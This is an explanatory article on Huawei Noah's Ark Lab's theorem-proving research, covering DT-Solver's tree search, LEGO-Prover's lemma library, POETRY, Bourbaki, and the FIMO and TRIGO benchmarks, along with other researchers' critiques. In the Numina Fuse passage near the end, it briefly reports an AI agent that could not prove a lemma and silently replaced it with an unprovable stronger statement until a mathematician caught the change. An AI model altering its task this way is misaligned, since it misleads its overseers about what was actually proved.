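# Huawei Noah's Ark Lab's research on automated theorem proving and mathematical reasoning

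## What does it mean for a machine to prove a theorem, and how does DT-Solver do it?

Huawei Noah's Ark Lab is the AI research lab of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Qiang Yang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set it up in 2012, according to the university. From 2023 the lab published a series of papers, most of them with universities, on getting language models to write proofs that a computer can check. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) presented the earliest prover in the series, DT-Solver, at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The thirteen researchers came from the lab, Sun Yat-sen University, Peking University and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The first author, Haiming Wang of Sun Yat-sen, did the work as an intern at the lab. Two later provers, LEGO-Prover and Bourbaki, split theorems into smaller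 pieces, and the lab also built two test sets, FIMO and TRIGO.

All of this work depends on proof assistants, programs such as Lean or Isabelle that check every step of a proof written in their own formal language. Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with a small Lean theorem, that a ≠ b implies a − b ≠ 0. Lean starts from a proof state, which consists of the available facts (here a ≠ b) and the goal still to be proved (here a − b ≠ 0). The user then enters tactics, commands that each turn one proof state into the next. The first tactic assumes the opposite of the goal, a − b = 0, and makes a contradiction the new goal. The second changes the goal to a = b, because proving that would contradict a ≠ b. The third uses a library theorem to derive a = b from a − b = 0, which leaves no goals and completes the proof.

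A machine proves a theorem by finding such a sequence of tactics without help. A wrong tactic does no harm, because the proof assistant rejects it. Choosing the right tactic is the hard part, because a tactic may use any theorem in the library, and mathlib, the main library for Lean, held 98,508 theorems in July 2023. A policy model, a language model trained on existing proofs, suggests the next tactic.

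Researchers compare provers by pass rate, the share of problems for which a prover finds a checked proof within a stated number of attempts or amount of time. The usual test set is miniF2F, which has 488 formal competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. It has few geometry and combinatorics problems because some proof assistants express them poorly, according to *MiniF2F* (2021). In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and ordinary-language statements disagree in more than half of the problems, and they published a corrected version. Scores on different versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

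### How best-first search gets stuck

One suggestion per state is rarely enough, so provers use tree search, trying several tactics from each state and choosing which branch to extend next. Polu and Sutskever (2020) introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for the Metamath proof assistant, in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, and most later work followed its pattern.

GPT-f keeps a queue of open goals and always expands the one with the best score. To expand a goal, it samples 32 tactics from the policy model, removes duplicates, and runs the rest through the verifier. Tactics that work produce new goals, which join the queue. The expanded goal leaves the queue permanently. By default, a goal's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics leading to it from the theorem. A goal reached by tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores log 0.5 + log 0.2 = log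 0.1. The search stops when it finds a proof or has expanded 128 goals.

Wang and colleagues saw two faults in best-first search. The first is that it samples one batch of tactics for each state and never returns to that state. Suppose that only one tactic from some state can lead to a proof, and that the policy model gives it a probability of 5%. Eight independent samples will include it about 34% of the time, and 32 samples about 81% of the time. Once the samples have missed the useful tactics on every branch, the queue is empty and the prover reports failure with most of its time left. On one mathlib theorem, about compositions of Lipschitz functions, best-first search stopped without a proof after 15 seconds, although it was allowed 300. DT-Solver proved the theorem in 58 seconds.

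Vishwakarma and Mishra (2023) encountered the same problem and chose a simpler remedy in *Enhancing Neural Theorem Proving through Data Augmentation and Dynamic Sampling Method*. They sample about 18 tactics per state at the start of the search and reduce the number towards six as time runs out. This fills the queue early on, but each state is still expanded only once.

The other fault, according to Wang and colleagues, is that earlier provers scored a proof state by itself and ignored the path that led to it. That is only partly fair to GPT-f, whose default score adds up probabilities along the whole path. The criticism better fits GPT-f's second scoring method, a value function, which is a model that scores how likely a proof state is to lead to a finished proof. Its only inputs are the goal and the sibling goals that the same tactic created. Even so, Polu and Sutskever used it to raise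 the pass rate of their 700-million-parameter model from 43.15% to 47.21%.

### Selection, expansion and backpropagation

DT-Solver replaces best-first search with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a proof state and each edge is a tactic. Every node also has a virtual child, which represents the option of getting more tactics from the policy model.

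The search repeats selection, expansion and backpropagation. Selection starts at the theorem and moves down the tree, taking the child with the highest score at each node. If that child is the node's virtual child, the descent stops and the search expands the node, even if it has expanded it before. In expansion, the policy model proposes a fixed number of tactics, the proof assistant runs them, and the value function scores any new states. Backpropagation carries each new score up to the root, adding it to a running total on every edge along the way and raising that edge's visit count by one. Dividing the total by the count gives the average score of everything found so far beneath that edge.

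The score in the selection step is a version of PUCT, a formula that weighs what has already gone well against what the search has barely tried. Write $s$ for the current state, $a_i$ for the tactic leading to its child $i$, $W(s,a_i)$ for the total on that edge, $N(s,a_i)$ for its visit count and $N(s,\cdot)$ for the visits to $s$ as a whole. The policy model gave the tactic the probability $p(a_i\mid s)$. An ordinary child then scores

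$$\frac{W(s,a_i)}{N(s,a_i)} + c\,p(a_i\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s,\cdot)}}{N(s,a_i)}$$

and the virtual child scores

$$\left(1-\max_i \frac{W(s,a_i)}{N(s,a_i)}\right) + c\left(1-\sum_i p(a_i\mid s)\right)\frac{\sqrt{N(s,\cdot)}}{|C(s)|}$$

where $|C(s)|$ is the number of ordinary children and $c$ is a constant, which Wang and colleagues set to 1. The virtual child's first term is large when even the best existing child looks poor. Its second is large when the tactics found so far account for little of the policy model's probability, and shrinks as the node gains children.

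For example, a state might have nine visits and two children, visited 5 and 4 times, with average values of 0.3 and 0.2 and tactic probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. The better child scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 3/5 = 0.36 and the virtual child scores 0.7 + 0.85 × 3/2 = 1.975, so the search expands the state again. If the values were instead 0.9 and 0.2 and the probabilities 0.8 and 0.05, the better child would score 0.9 + 0.8 × 3/5 = 1.38 and the virtual child 0.1 + 0.15 × 3/2 = 0.325, so the search would move down the tree.

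One of the paper's examples illustrates this with the theorem that, for x between 0 and 1, xʸ ≤ xᶻ exactly when z ≤ y. DT-Solver at first missed a rewriting step it needed. After exploring other branches nine times, it returned to the state where it had missed that step, although 20 states had not yet been expanded. It then found an 11-step proof. Best-first search with the same policy model ran out of candidates before finding one.

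### What the value function reads

To train the value function, Wang and colleagues first ran the search on theorems from the training set, using tactic probabilities in place of the value scores they didn't yet have. They labelled each path through the resulting trees by whether it proved the theorem, and trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, to predict the label. They included the path because they had observed that states along correct proofs tend to resemble one another more than states along wrong turns do.

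They tried four inputs on mathlib, each with 8 samples per expansion. The current state alone gave a pass rate of 48.2%. Adding the original theorem gave 48.9%, and adding the previous state instead gave 49.6%. The whole path gave 48.4%, although it was the most accurate classifier of the four, with 70.7% accuracy against 66.4% for the current state alone.

The better classifier did not make the better prover, partly because RoBERTa limits the length of its input. 53% of the whole-path inputs exceeded that limit, so the program cut off their beginnings, including the theorem itself. On a subset of theorems with short proofs, where nothing needed cutting, the whole path did beat theorem plus current state, by 93.2% to 90.7%. The main experiments nevertheless use the whole-path version.

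### How much DT-Solver gained

Wang and colleagues compared search methods on 1,580 theorems from mathlib and 600 from PISA, a collection drawn from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. They kept the policy model the same in each comparison and stopped each search after 300 seconds or 128 expansions, whichever came first. On mathlib they used two policy models, Expert iteration, which has learned from proofs found in earlier searches, and the weaker PACT. On PISA they used Lisa. The times in the table are averages over all searches, including failed ones.

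| Policy model and library | Samples per expansion | Best-first search | DT-Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, mathlib | 8 | 39.9% (61 s) | 48.4% (168 s) |
| Expert iteration, mathlib | 32 | 45.9% (149 s) | 48.2% (175 s) |
| PACT, mathlib | 8 | 22.6% (23 s) | 37.3% (204 s) |
| PACT, mathlib | 32 | 35.1% (165 s) | 39.3% (204 s) |
| Lisa, PISA | 8 | 16.8% (59 s) | 26.7% (177 s) |
| Lisa, PISA | 32 | 27.3% (229 s) | 27.6% (229 s) |

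The paper's headline improvement of 6.65 percentage points is the mean of these six comparisons, but the gain depends heavily on the number of samples. It averages 11 points with 8 samples and a little over 2 with 32, where the gain on PISA is about two theorems out of 600. This is expected, because a larger first sample usually includes the tactic that a smaller one misses, which leaves less for a second visit to recover.

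Time matters as well. At 8 samples DT-Solver searches for nearly three times as long as best-first search on mathlib with the stronger policy model, and almost nine times as long with PACT. Much of the gap exists because best-first search quits early, which is exactly the fault under repair, so the extra time is not in itself a mark against DT-Solver. But a fairer comparison sets its 8-sample runs beside best-first search with 32 samples, where the times are closer. The advantage on mathlib with Expert iteration is then 2.5 points for 19 more seconds. On PISA, DT-Solver comes out 0.6 points behind but 53 seconds faster. (Wang and colleagues write that at 32 samples DT-Solver needs only 10.2 seconds more than best-first search with Expert iteration; their own averages differ by 26.)

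The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, which is to restart best-first search when it fails early. Polu and Sutskever did this routinely, and their pass rate on Metamath's validation theorems rose from 42.9% with two attempts to 56.5% with 32. Wang and colleagues report single searches. Restarting best-first search until the 300 seconds were up would have recovered some of the missed tactics, though it would also have repeated work that DT-Solver keeps.

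The evidence strongly suggests that most of the gain came from re-expansion rather than the trained value function. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained value function with plain log-probability but kept the virtual child, the pass rate was still 47.9%, which preserves 8.0 of the 8.5 points gained. With the trained value function but no virtual child, the search reached only 40.9%, and on PISA it did worse than best-first search. The best of the four inputs adds 1.7 points over log-probability. Even that difference is uncertain, because a pass rate near 48% on 1,580 theorems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, although testing every version on the same theorems reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

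Wang and colleagues re-implemented all of the competing methods because none of the earlier groups had released code. They could not match the original pre-training because that data was not public either. The comparison between the two search methods still holds, since both ran on the same rebuilt policy models, but it does not establish that DT-Solver would have beaten the original systems.

Wang and colleagues write that DT-Solver's failures were mostly due to the policy model never generating a suitable tactic, which no way of ordering the search can make up for.

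### Value-guided search in 2025 and 2026

Later provers addressed that weakness with far more training, and several still used search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that uses one network of 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and to estimate how many more steps a proof will need. Its main training phase took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's AI chips, compared with about 1,100 hours on older Nvidia chips for DT-Solver's training. AlphaProof also samples further tactics for states along critical paths, which addresses the same difficulty as DT-Solver's virtual child. With a policy this strong, longer search continued to help, and increasing it from 2 minutes to 12 hours of chip time per problem added more than 10 points on two sets of hard competition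 problems.

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team (2025) describes a search guided by a variant of PUCT, in which one language model serves as both policy and value function and can sample new tactics as the search goes on. The model's prompt includes the tactics that led to the current state. These are redundant in principle, since the proof state contains everything Lean needs, but the team found that including them made the search go in circles less often. This lends some support to the idea behind DT-Solver's whole-path value function, though the team doesn't quantify the effect. The team also avoids using the model's raw probability for a tactic, because it undervalues tactics that can be written in several equivalent ways. DT-Solver's formula for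 the virtual child uses these raw probabilities, so it probably overrates re-expansion when such tactics are available.

The Harmonic Team's system resembles DT-Solver, but the resemblance is not evidence that it was derived from DT-Solver. The team names four systems as similar to its own, including AlphaProof and Meta's 2022 HyperTree Proof Search, but not DT-Solver.

The highest miniF2F scores now come from a rival approach, in which a large language model writes a whole proof as text, often after long reasoning, and then hands it to Lean. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. NanoProof itself, a small open prover modelled on AlphaProof with both a value function and renewed sampling, reaches 50.8% with 16 attempts. Even for provers that work tactic by tactic, the BFS-Prover team argues that plain best-first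 search, with a large pre-trained policy and no value function, can beat Monte Carlo methods. DT-Solver's shrinking gains at 32 samples are consistent with this.

Value functions are also used in whole-proof generation. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) treats each failed proof as a node in a tree and uses a trained value function to choose between repairing one of the failures, with the help of Lean's error messages, and starting a new proof. DT-Solver makes a similar choice at every state, between continuing from the steps it already has and asking the language model again, but it works with individual steps rather than entire proofs.

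Other researchers have worked on the policy model itself. In *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out that standard training rewards a model for getting each tactic right on the first try, whereas a search gives it many tries. They changed the training objective to account for the number of tries, which raised the success rate under all six search strategies they tested. The gain was larger with 256 expansions than with 16.

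As Kripner and Straka say, it is still an open question whether a small model with a good search can match a large one that writes proofs outright, given the same computing power. The published scores are not enough to answer it, because NanoProof was trained from scratch, while provers such as BFS-Prover build on a general language model and the computing power reported for them excludes that model's pre-training.

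## Does splitting a theorem into lemmas and subgoals help?

DT-Solver builds a proof one tactic at a time, and the number of possible tactic sequences grows quickly with the length of the proof. Mathematicians usually split long proofs into lemmas, smaller statements that they prove and use in the main proof. A good lemma can also help with many later theorems. After DT-Solver, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and its partners built several provers on this idea.

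*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin et al., 2024) presented a prover that stores its lemmas in a growing library. Four of the twelve authors worked at the lab, and Haiming Wang was again the first author. The method involves no training. It prompts ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for proofs, which Isabelle then checks.

### How LEGO-Prover works

LEGO-Prover builds on Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method that Albert Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. In that method, a language model receives a problem and a proof in ordinary language, and writes an Isabelle version of the proof in one go. Where a step fails, the program tries a list of standard tactics and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automated provers. LEGO-Prover keeps this repair procedure and adds the library, which two processes, called the prover and the evolver, use in parallel.

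The prover starts from an informal proof that either a human wrote or GPT-4 drafted in advance. ChatGPT rewrites it as a list of steps closer to the structure of Isabelle code. It also proposes "requests", statements of lemmas that might be useful. The program then searches the library for lemmas similar to the requests and to the problem, and adds a few to the next prompt. ChatGPT then writes a complete Isabelle file, which may contain lemmas as well as the main theorem. Every lemma that Isabelle accepts enters the library, and the statement of every lemma that fails joins the list of requests.

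Lemmas from a particular proof are often too specific to help elsewhere, so an evolver produces new ones. It picks requests and prompts ChatGPT to prove them. It also picks stored lemmas and prompts ChatGPT for new versions, for example with variables in place of numbers, in more or fewer dimensions, or reduced to the key idea. Isabelle checks the results, and the program discards any that are too similar to a stored lemma.

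One retrieved lemma says that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x. Its proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

$$\left(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2x}}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

Expanding the square gives x + 1/(2x) − 2√(1/2) ≥ 0, where 2√(1/2) = √2. The problem was to show that 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x). ChatGPT copied the lemma and its proof into the file, applied it to x, and then only had to rearrange the result. The example shows the mechanism working, but the lemma is almost the problem itself, and few other problems seem likely to need it.

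### What the library added

Wang and colleagues gave LEGO-Prover 100 attempts at each miniF2F problem. The pass rate depended on who had written the informal proof.

| Informal proofs | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by GPT-4 | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| Written by humans | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Solved with either | 57.0% | 50.0% |

The best earlier method in the comparison, which also used ChatGPT, solved 48.0% of the validation problems and 45.5% of the test problems. LEGO-Prover did better on the test problems only when it had human-written proofs to work from.

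By the end, the library held 22,532 lemmas. About 11% came from the prover, 38% from requests that the evolver had proved, and 51% from the evolver's rewriting of existing lemmas. To measure the library's effect, Wang and colleagues removed it and the evolver, then reran the prover on the validation problems with human-written proofs. After 100 attempts, the pass rate was 50.4% without the library and 55.3% with it, a difference of 12 problems. The October 2023 preprint of *LEGO-Prover* has the same test results but gives this comparison after 50 attempts, when the pass rate was 47.1% without the library and 50.4% with it.

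LEGO-Prover reached 50.4% in 50 attempts with the library and in 100 without it, so the library helped about as much as doubling the number of attempts. It saves compute only if an attempt with the library uses less than two attempts without it, which seems unlikely. The program ran eight evolver processes for every three prover processes. If they all used about the same amount of compute, each attempt with the library took more than three times as much compute as one without it.

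Wang and colleagues also read through the 135 validation proofs found with human-written informal proofs. Stored lemmas helped in 24% of them. In about half of these, ChatGPT copied the lemma, and in the others it used the lemma as a model for a new one. For instance, for a problem about the product of (4k + 4)/(4k) for k from 1 to 501, it retrieved a lemma about the product of the numbers 4k. That lemma didn't apply, but ChatGPT wrote and proved a suitable one with the same kind of induction.

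### Do the lemmas get reused?

The case for a shared library is that its lemmas help with several problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for such reuse in the logs that Wang and colleagues had released. They reported in *Library Learning Doesn't* that 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, had appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. One of these lemmas appeared word for word in two solutions. When they searched for lemma names instead, to allow for small changes to the text, they found six that appeared in two solutions and none in three.

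The logs cover only the final, successful attempt at each solved problem, so they can't show whether the evolver used old lemmas to prove new ones. To test whether sharing a library helps in any way, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library. Over two trials, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. But they used just 12 problems, which left few opportunities for work on one problem to help with another, and they acknowledge that this put LEGO-Prover at a disadvantage.

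In their larger second study, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran both LEGO-Prover and Draft, Sketch, and Prove on miniF2F test problems with three newer OpenAI models, with three trials per setting. Of 189 successful LEGO-Prover proofs with GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one problem's solution. They also measured how much of a lemma's text survived in a solution after edits. By this measure, retrieved lemmas influenced individual proofs but were no more likely to influence two proofs than lemmas the prover had never retrieved.

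### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

The 2025 study also found that one LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as one Draft, Sketch, and Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini. The last column of the table shows LEGO-Prover's pass rate when its total cost was limited to that of Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which allowed it between 3 and 17 attempts per problem. Otherwise, both methods had 100 attempts per problem with GPT-4o-mini and 50 with the other models.

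| Model and share of test problems | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

With equal attempts LEGO-Prover won everywhere except with GPT-4o-mini. With equal cost the advantage disappeared.

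A few attempts may be too few for LEGO-Prover's library to grow, and Wang and colleagues had found that the library helped little at first. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also did the reverse, giving Draft, Sketch, and Prove enough extra attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full budget. Draft, Sketch, and Prove stayed far ahead with GPT-4o-mini, and the two methods were about level with GPT-4o. The researchers could not afford a long enough run with o3-mini, so LEGO-Prover might still pull ahead with that model on a larger budget.

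The GPT-4o-mini result needs some caution. Draft, Sketch, and Prove scored 35.9% with that model, close to the 38.5% Wang and colleagues had reported with GPT-3.5, but LEGO-Prover fell from 50.0% to 25.8%. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reworded the prompts and found no sign that they were the cause, though they tested this on only about a dozen problems from each half of miniF2F. Something about the newer model, or about the changes needed to run LEGO-Prover on it, may have hurt LEGO-Prover in particular. The GPT-4o results don't have such an obvious problem, but they come from small samples. The 5% sample has 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 percentage points. In the runs on samples, the released code also gave the evolver all the test problems, not only those in the sample, and the effects of this are unclear.

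The evidence still favours the sceptics, although none of their experiments repeats the original one with GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues compared methods by number of attempts and did not account for the evolver's work, so LEGO-Prover's gain most likely came from making many more calls to the language model for each attempt. This finding is more about the library than about splitting, since a lemma can make one proof easier even if it is never reused. The problems in miniF2F may also be too varied to offer many chances for reuse.

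### Proving an outline first

Not every intermediate claim can become a separate lemma, because many depend on variables introduced earlier in the proof. POETRY, the prover described in *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), avoids this problem by leaving such claims where they are and postponing their proofs. The paper is by researchers from Sun Yat-sen University, Noah's Ark Lab and six other institutions.

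POETRY uses "sorry", an Isabelle command that accepts a claim without proof. It first searches for an outline, which is a proof of the theorem in which every intermediate claim ends in "sorry". Isabelle can confirm that the theorem follows from these claims before any of them is proved. POETRY then searches for an outline of each claim in the same way, down to ten levels if necessary. If it fails to prove a claim, it goes back up and looks for a different outline.

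An outline can pass the check and still be worthless. For example, an outline could derive a + b = b + a from the false claim that a = b. Isabelle would accept it, and the mistake would show up only when the search failed to prove a = b. The benefit of outlines is that each search is short. When the researchers cut human-written proofs from Isabelle's libraries into outlines to train their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average length fell from 12.7 steps to 3.3.

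The POETRY paper compares its method with an ordinary best-first search that used the same kind of model, trained on the same proofs without the "sorry" commands. Both had one attempt per theorem and the same search settings, and POETRY had a limit of 600 seconds. This comparison isolates the effect of splitting much better than the original LEGO-Prover experiments did.

| Theorems | Step-by-step search | POETRY |
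|---|---|---|
| miniF2F validation | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| miniF2F test | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| PISA, all | 48.9% | 49.6% |
| PISA, proofs with one level | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| PISA, proofs with several levels | 11.1% | 13.6% |

On PISA the gain comes from theorems whose human-written proofs have several levels, as one would expect if outlines were the cause. The longest proof found grew from 10 steps to 26 on PISA and from 3 to 18 on miniF2F. But the gains are modest. POETRY solved 12 more of the 244 miniF2F test problems. The method of generating tactics mattered at least as much. When the researchers replaced beam search, which guarantees that all suggestions differ, with random sampling, the step-by-step prover's success rate dropped from 37.3% to 31.5%.

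POETRY proved 99 PISA theorems that the step-by-step search missed, but its total was only about 16 higher, so the step-by-step search must have proved more than 80 that POETRY missed. Running both would have proved more theorems than either alone, using roughly twice the compute.

### Subgoals inside the search

*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the search to determine when to set a subgoal. Four of the six authors were at Noah's Ark Lab. Bourbaki works in Lean and uses existing language models with about 7 billion parameters.

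It keeps a stack of goals, with the original theorem at the bottom, and always works on the goal at the top. The language model may suggest an ordinary tactic or a new statement to prove. For instance, to show that n(n + 1) is even, it might first propose that either n or n + 1 is even. A new statement goes on top of the stack and stays on the stack until Lean accepts a proof of it. Suggestions that are neither valid tactics nor valid statements change nothing.

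This gives the search some feedback before the whole proof is complete. Zimmer and colleagues express the aim as maximizing the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left(R(s_t,\bar g_0)+\lambda R(s_t,\bar g_t)\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the proof after $t$ steps, $\bar g_0$ is the original theorem and $\bar g_t$ is the goal at the top of the stack. The reward $R$ is 1 for a solved goal and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much subgoals count. In practice, Bourbaki scores a state by the depth of the proof and the number of subgoals solved, and uses these scores in a form of Monte Carlo tree search to choose where to continue. Unlike DT-Solver, Bourbaki has no trained value function. The drawback is that an easy but irrelevant subgoal can count as much as a useful one.

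Zimmer and colleagues tested Bourbaki on *PutnamBench*, a set of formalized problems from the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. It solved 26 of 658 problems using two models together, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, with up to 512 samples per problem. The best previous result for models of this size was 23, by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 1,024 samples.

Comparing results from the same model gives better evidence about the method. With 128 samples, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 15 problems by writing whole proofs and 23 with Bourbaki's search. With STP, an older prover, Bourbaki raised the total from 6 to 7 at 64 samples and from 7 to 8 at 128. The improvement with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is substantial, but it can't be attributed to the subgoals alone, because the whole-proof method used no tree search. Computing time may also differ, since Bourbaki can ask the model for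 up to ten tactics at a single point in the proof. Zimmer and colleagues match the number of samples but don't report computing time, which is an important omission after LEGO-Prover.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, which lists Bourbaki as solving 14 problems at the same budget, not 26. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

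### PutnamBench in 2026

When PutnamBench appeared in 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that the methods they had tried solved just 1 of its 640 Lean problems. The creators expected that progress would need breakthroughs in inventing lemmas, planning proofs, and using existing formal libraries.

By January 2026 PutnamBench had grown to 672 problems, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover led the leaderboard with 668 solved. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, solved 28 in a single attempt with ten tool calls, slightly more than Bourbaki's published total. By August 25, Aleph Prover had solved all 672 at an average cost of about $74 per problem, which leaves the benchmark little room to show further progress.

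Aleph's proofs contain about 18 lemmas on average, so at least one of the best systems clearly uses splitting, although this doesn't show how much it contributes. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes experience with Fuse, an application in which AI agents formalize mathematics in Lean. Splitting a project into lemmas let agents work in parallel, let cheaper models do most of the proving, and kept failures from spreading. It also created a new source of error. In one project, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger statement that was impossible to prove, and a mathematician had to catch the change.

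Fuse reuses results differently from LEGO-Prover. One of its agents searches mathlib and the current project for existing results so that the other agents don't have to restate them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had suspected that human-made libraries would serve language models better than libraries the models build themselves. Fuse also split tasks partly because its agents often failed to finish long ones in early 2026. As the agents improved, Asher and colleagues removed the parts of Fuse that existed only to keep tasks short, but they did not measure the effect.

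## What do FIMO and TRIGO test, and how well do models do on them?

In 2023, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and several universities released FIMO and TRIGO, two test sets with a narrower focus than miniF2F. FIMO contains only problems of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) standard, whereas only 40 of the 488 problems in miniF2F come from the IMO, the leading contest for school students. TRIGO contains trigonometric expressions to simplify, which takes much less insight than solving IMO problems but a lot of exact work with numbers and formulas.

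### Translating olympiad problems with feedback

*FIMO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the IMO shortlists of 2006 to 2021. Each shortlist has around 30 problems, and the organizers choose six of them for the contest. Liu and colleagues took the algebra and number theory problems, 245 in all if each part of a multi-part problem counts separately. They left out geometry and combinatorics, which were harder to express in Lean.

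Many olympiad problems ask for an answer, but Lean requires a statement to prove, so FIMO adds the answer to these problems. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (k, n) for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The FIMO version asks for a proof that (2, 4) is the only such pair. This is easier than the original problem, since a contestant would have to find the pair first.

Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4 to translate the problems from ordinary language into the language of the proof assistant Lean, a process called autoformalization. Lean checked each translation for errors such as undefined names, and GPT-4 received the error messages and tried again. A translation can pass this check and still mean something different from the original, so people compared each translation with the original and sent GPT-4 comments on any mistakes. GPT-4 had up to five rounds per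 problem.

One problem is to show that every set X of 10,000 integers, none divisible by 47, has a subset Y of 2,007 elements such that a − b + c − d + e is never divisible by 47 when a, b, c, d and e are in Y. GPT-4 first translated this into the weaker claim that some such X and Y exist. That is trivial, because if every member of X leaves remainder 1 when divided by 47, so does a − b + c − d + e. After a person told GPT-4 that X was a premise and not part of the goal, its next translation correctly began with "for every X".

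The corrected version still has a mistake, although the paper presents it as a success. It uses natural numbers instead of integers, and subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a, b, c, d and e are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expression should equal 3, but Lean evaluates it to 5.

GPT-4 produced acceptable translations of 80 of the 245 problems without feedback and 149 with it. Those 149 translations became FIMO. Some of the improvement may have come from having several tries rather than from the feedback, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

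Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a baseline, giving it eight attempts at each problem. It first wrote a proof in ordinary language and then one in Lean. It proved none of FIMO's 149 problems, although the same method solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. When given human-written solutions, GPT-4 still proved none of the FIMO problems, and its miniF2F score fell to 14.3%, perhaps because its own drafts varied more from one attempt to the next. On one problem from 2008, it followed the plan of the official solution but misused a Lean tactic.

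FIMO has no formal proofs, so when a prover fails, it is unclear whether the problem is too hard or the translation is false. Liu and colleagues thought "a very small number of errors" might remain.

### Simplifying trigonometric expressions

Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *TRIGO*, presented their test set at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. In one of its problems, the model has to prove in Lean that

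$$\sin\frac{\pi}{3}+2\cos^2\frac{\pi}{12}-\cos\frac{\pi}{2}=\sqrt3+1$$

The values sin(π/3) = √3/2 and cos(π/2) = 0 are standard. To deal with π/12, one has to notice that it is half of π/6 and apply the half-angle formula:

$$\cos^2\frac{\pi}{12}=\cos^2\left(\frac12\cdot\frac{\pi}{6}\right)=\frac{1+\cos(\pi/6)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\sqrt3}{4}$$

Twice this is 1 + √3/2, and adding √3/2 gives √3 + 1. In Lean, the model must write the middle equation itself, using the "have" tactic, which introduces a new statement to prove.

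Xiong and colleagues collected 427 school problems from an online question bank. Annotators entered each simplification one equation at a time, and a program accepted an equation only if it matched one of 85 rules, such as cos π = −1 or the formula for tan(x + y). The researchers then converted these steps into Lean proofs, partly by program and partly by hand. They kept 86 of the problems for testing and added 453 test problems from other websites. They also generated artificial problems by combining one, two or three randomly chosen rules, with 9,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems for each number of rules.

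The main tests used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with best-first search. The table shows pass rates for the large version of GPT-2. PACT is training data extracted from existing Lean proofs.

| Training before the final test | School | Web | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGO only | 12.8% | 13.0% | 71.6% | 23.4% | 1.7% |
| PACT, then TRIGO | 32.6% | 25.6% | 77.3% | 44.2% | 19.0% |
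| PACT, then all generated problems | 23.3% | 13.0% | 84.3% | 60.1% | 25.3% |

(For the school and web columns, the model in the last row also trained on school problems.)

With PACT, the pass rate falls from 77.3% on problems with one rule to 19.0% on those with three. If the model handled each rule independently with a 77.3% chance of success, it would still solve about 46% of the three-rule problems, so combining rules seems to add difficulty of its own. More training on generated problems raised scores on those problems but lowered them on the school and web problems, so generated problems are a poor substitute for real ones.

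Xiong and colleagues also generated tests with unfamiliar angles, such as π/7 and π/9, and with larger multiples. Every model scored 0% on these tests. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than best-first search on generated problems, solving 5.9% of those with three rules. The researchers attributed its weaker performance to the lack of a good value function.

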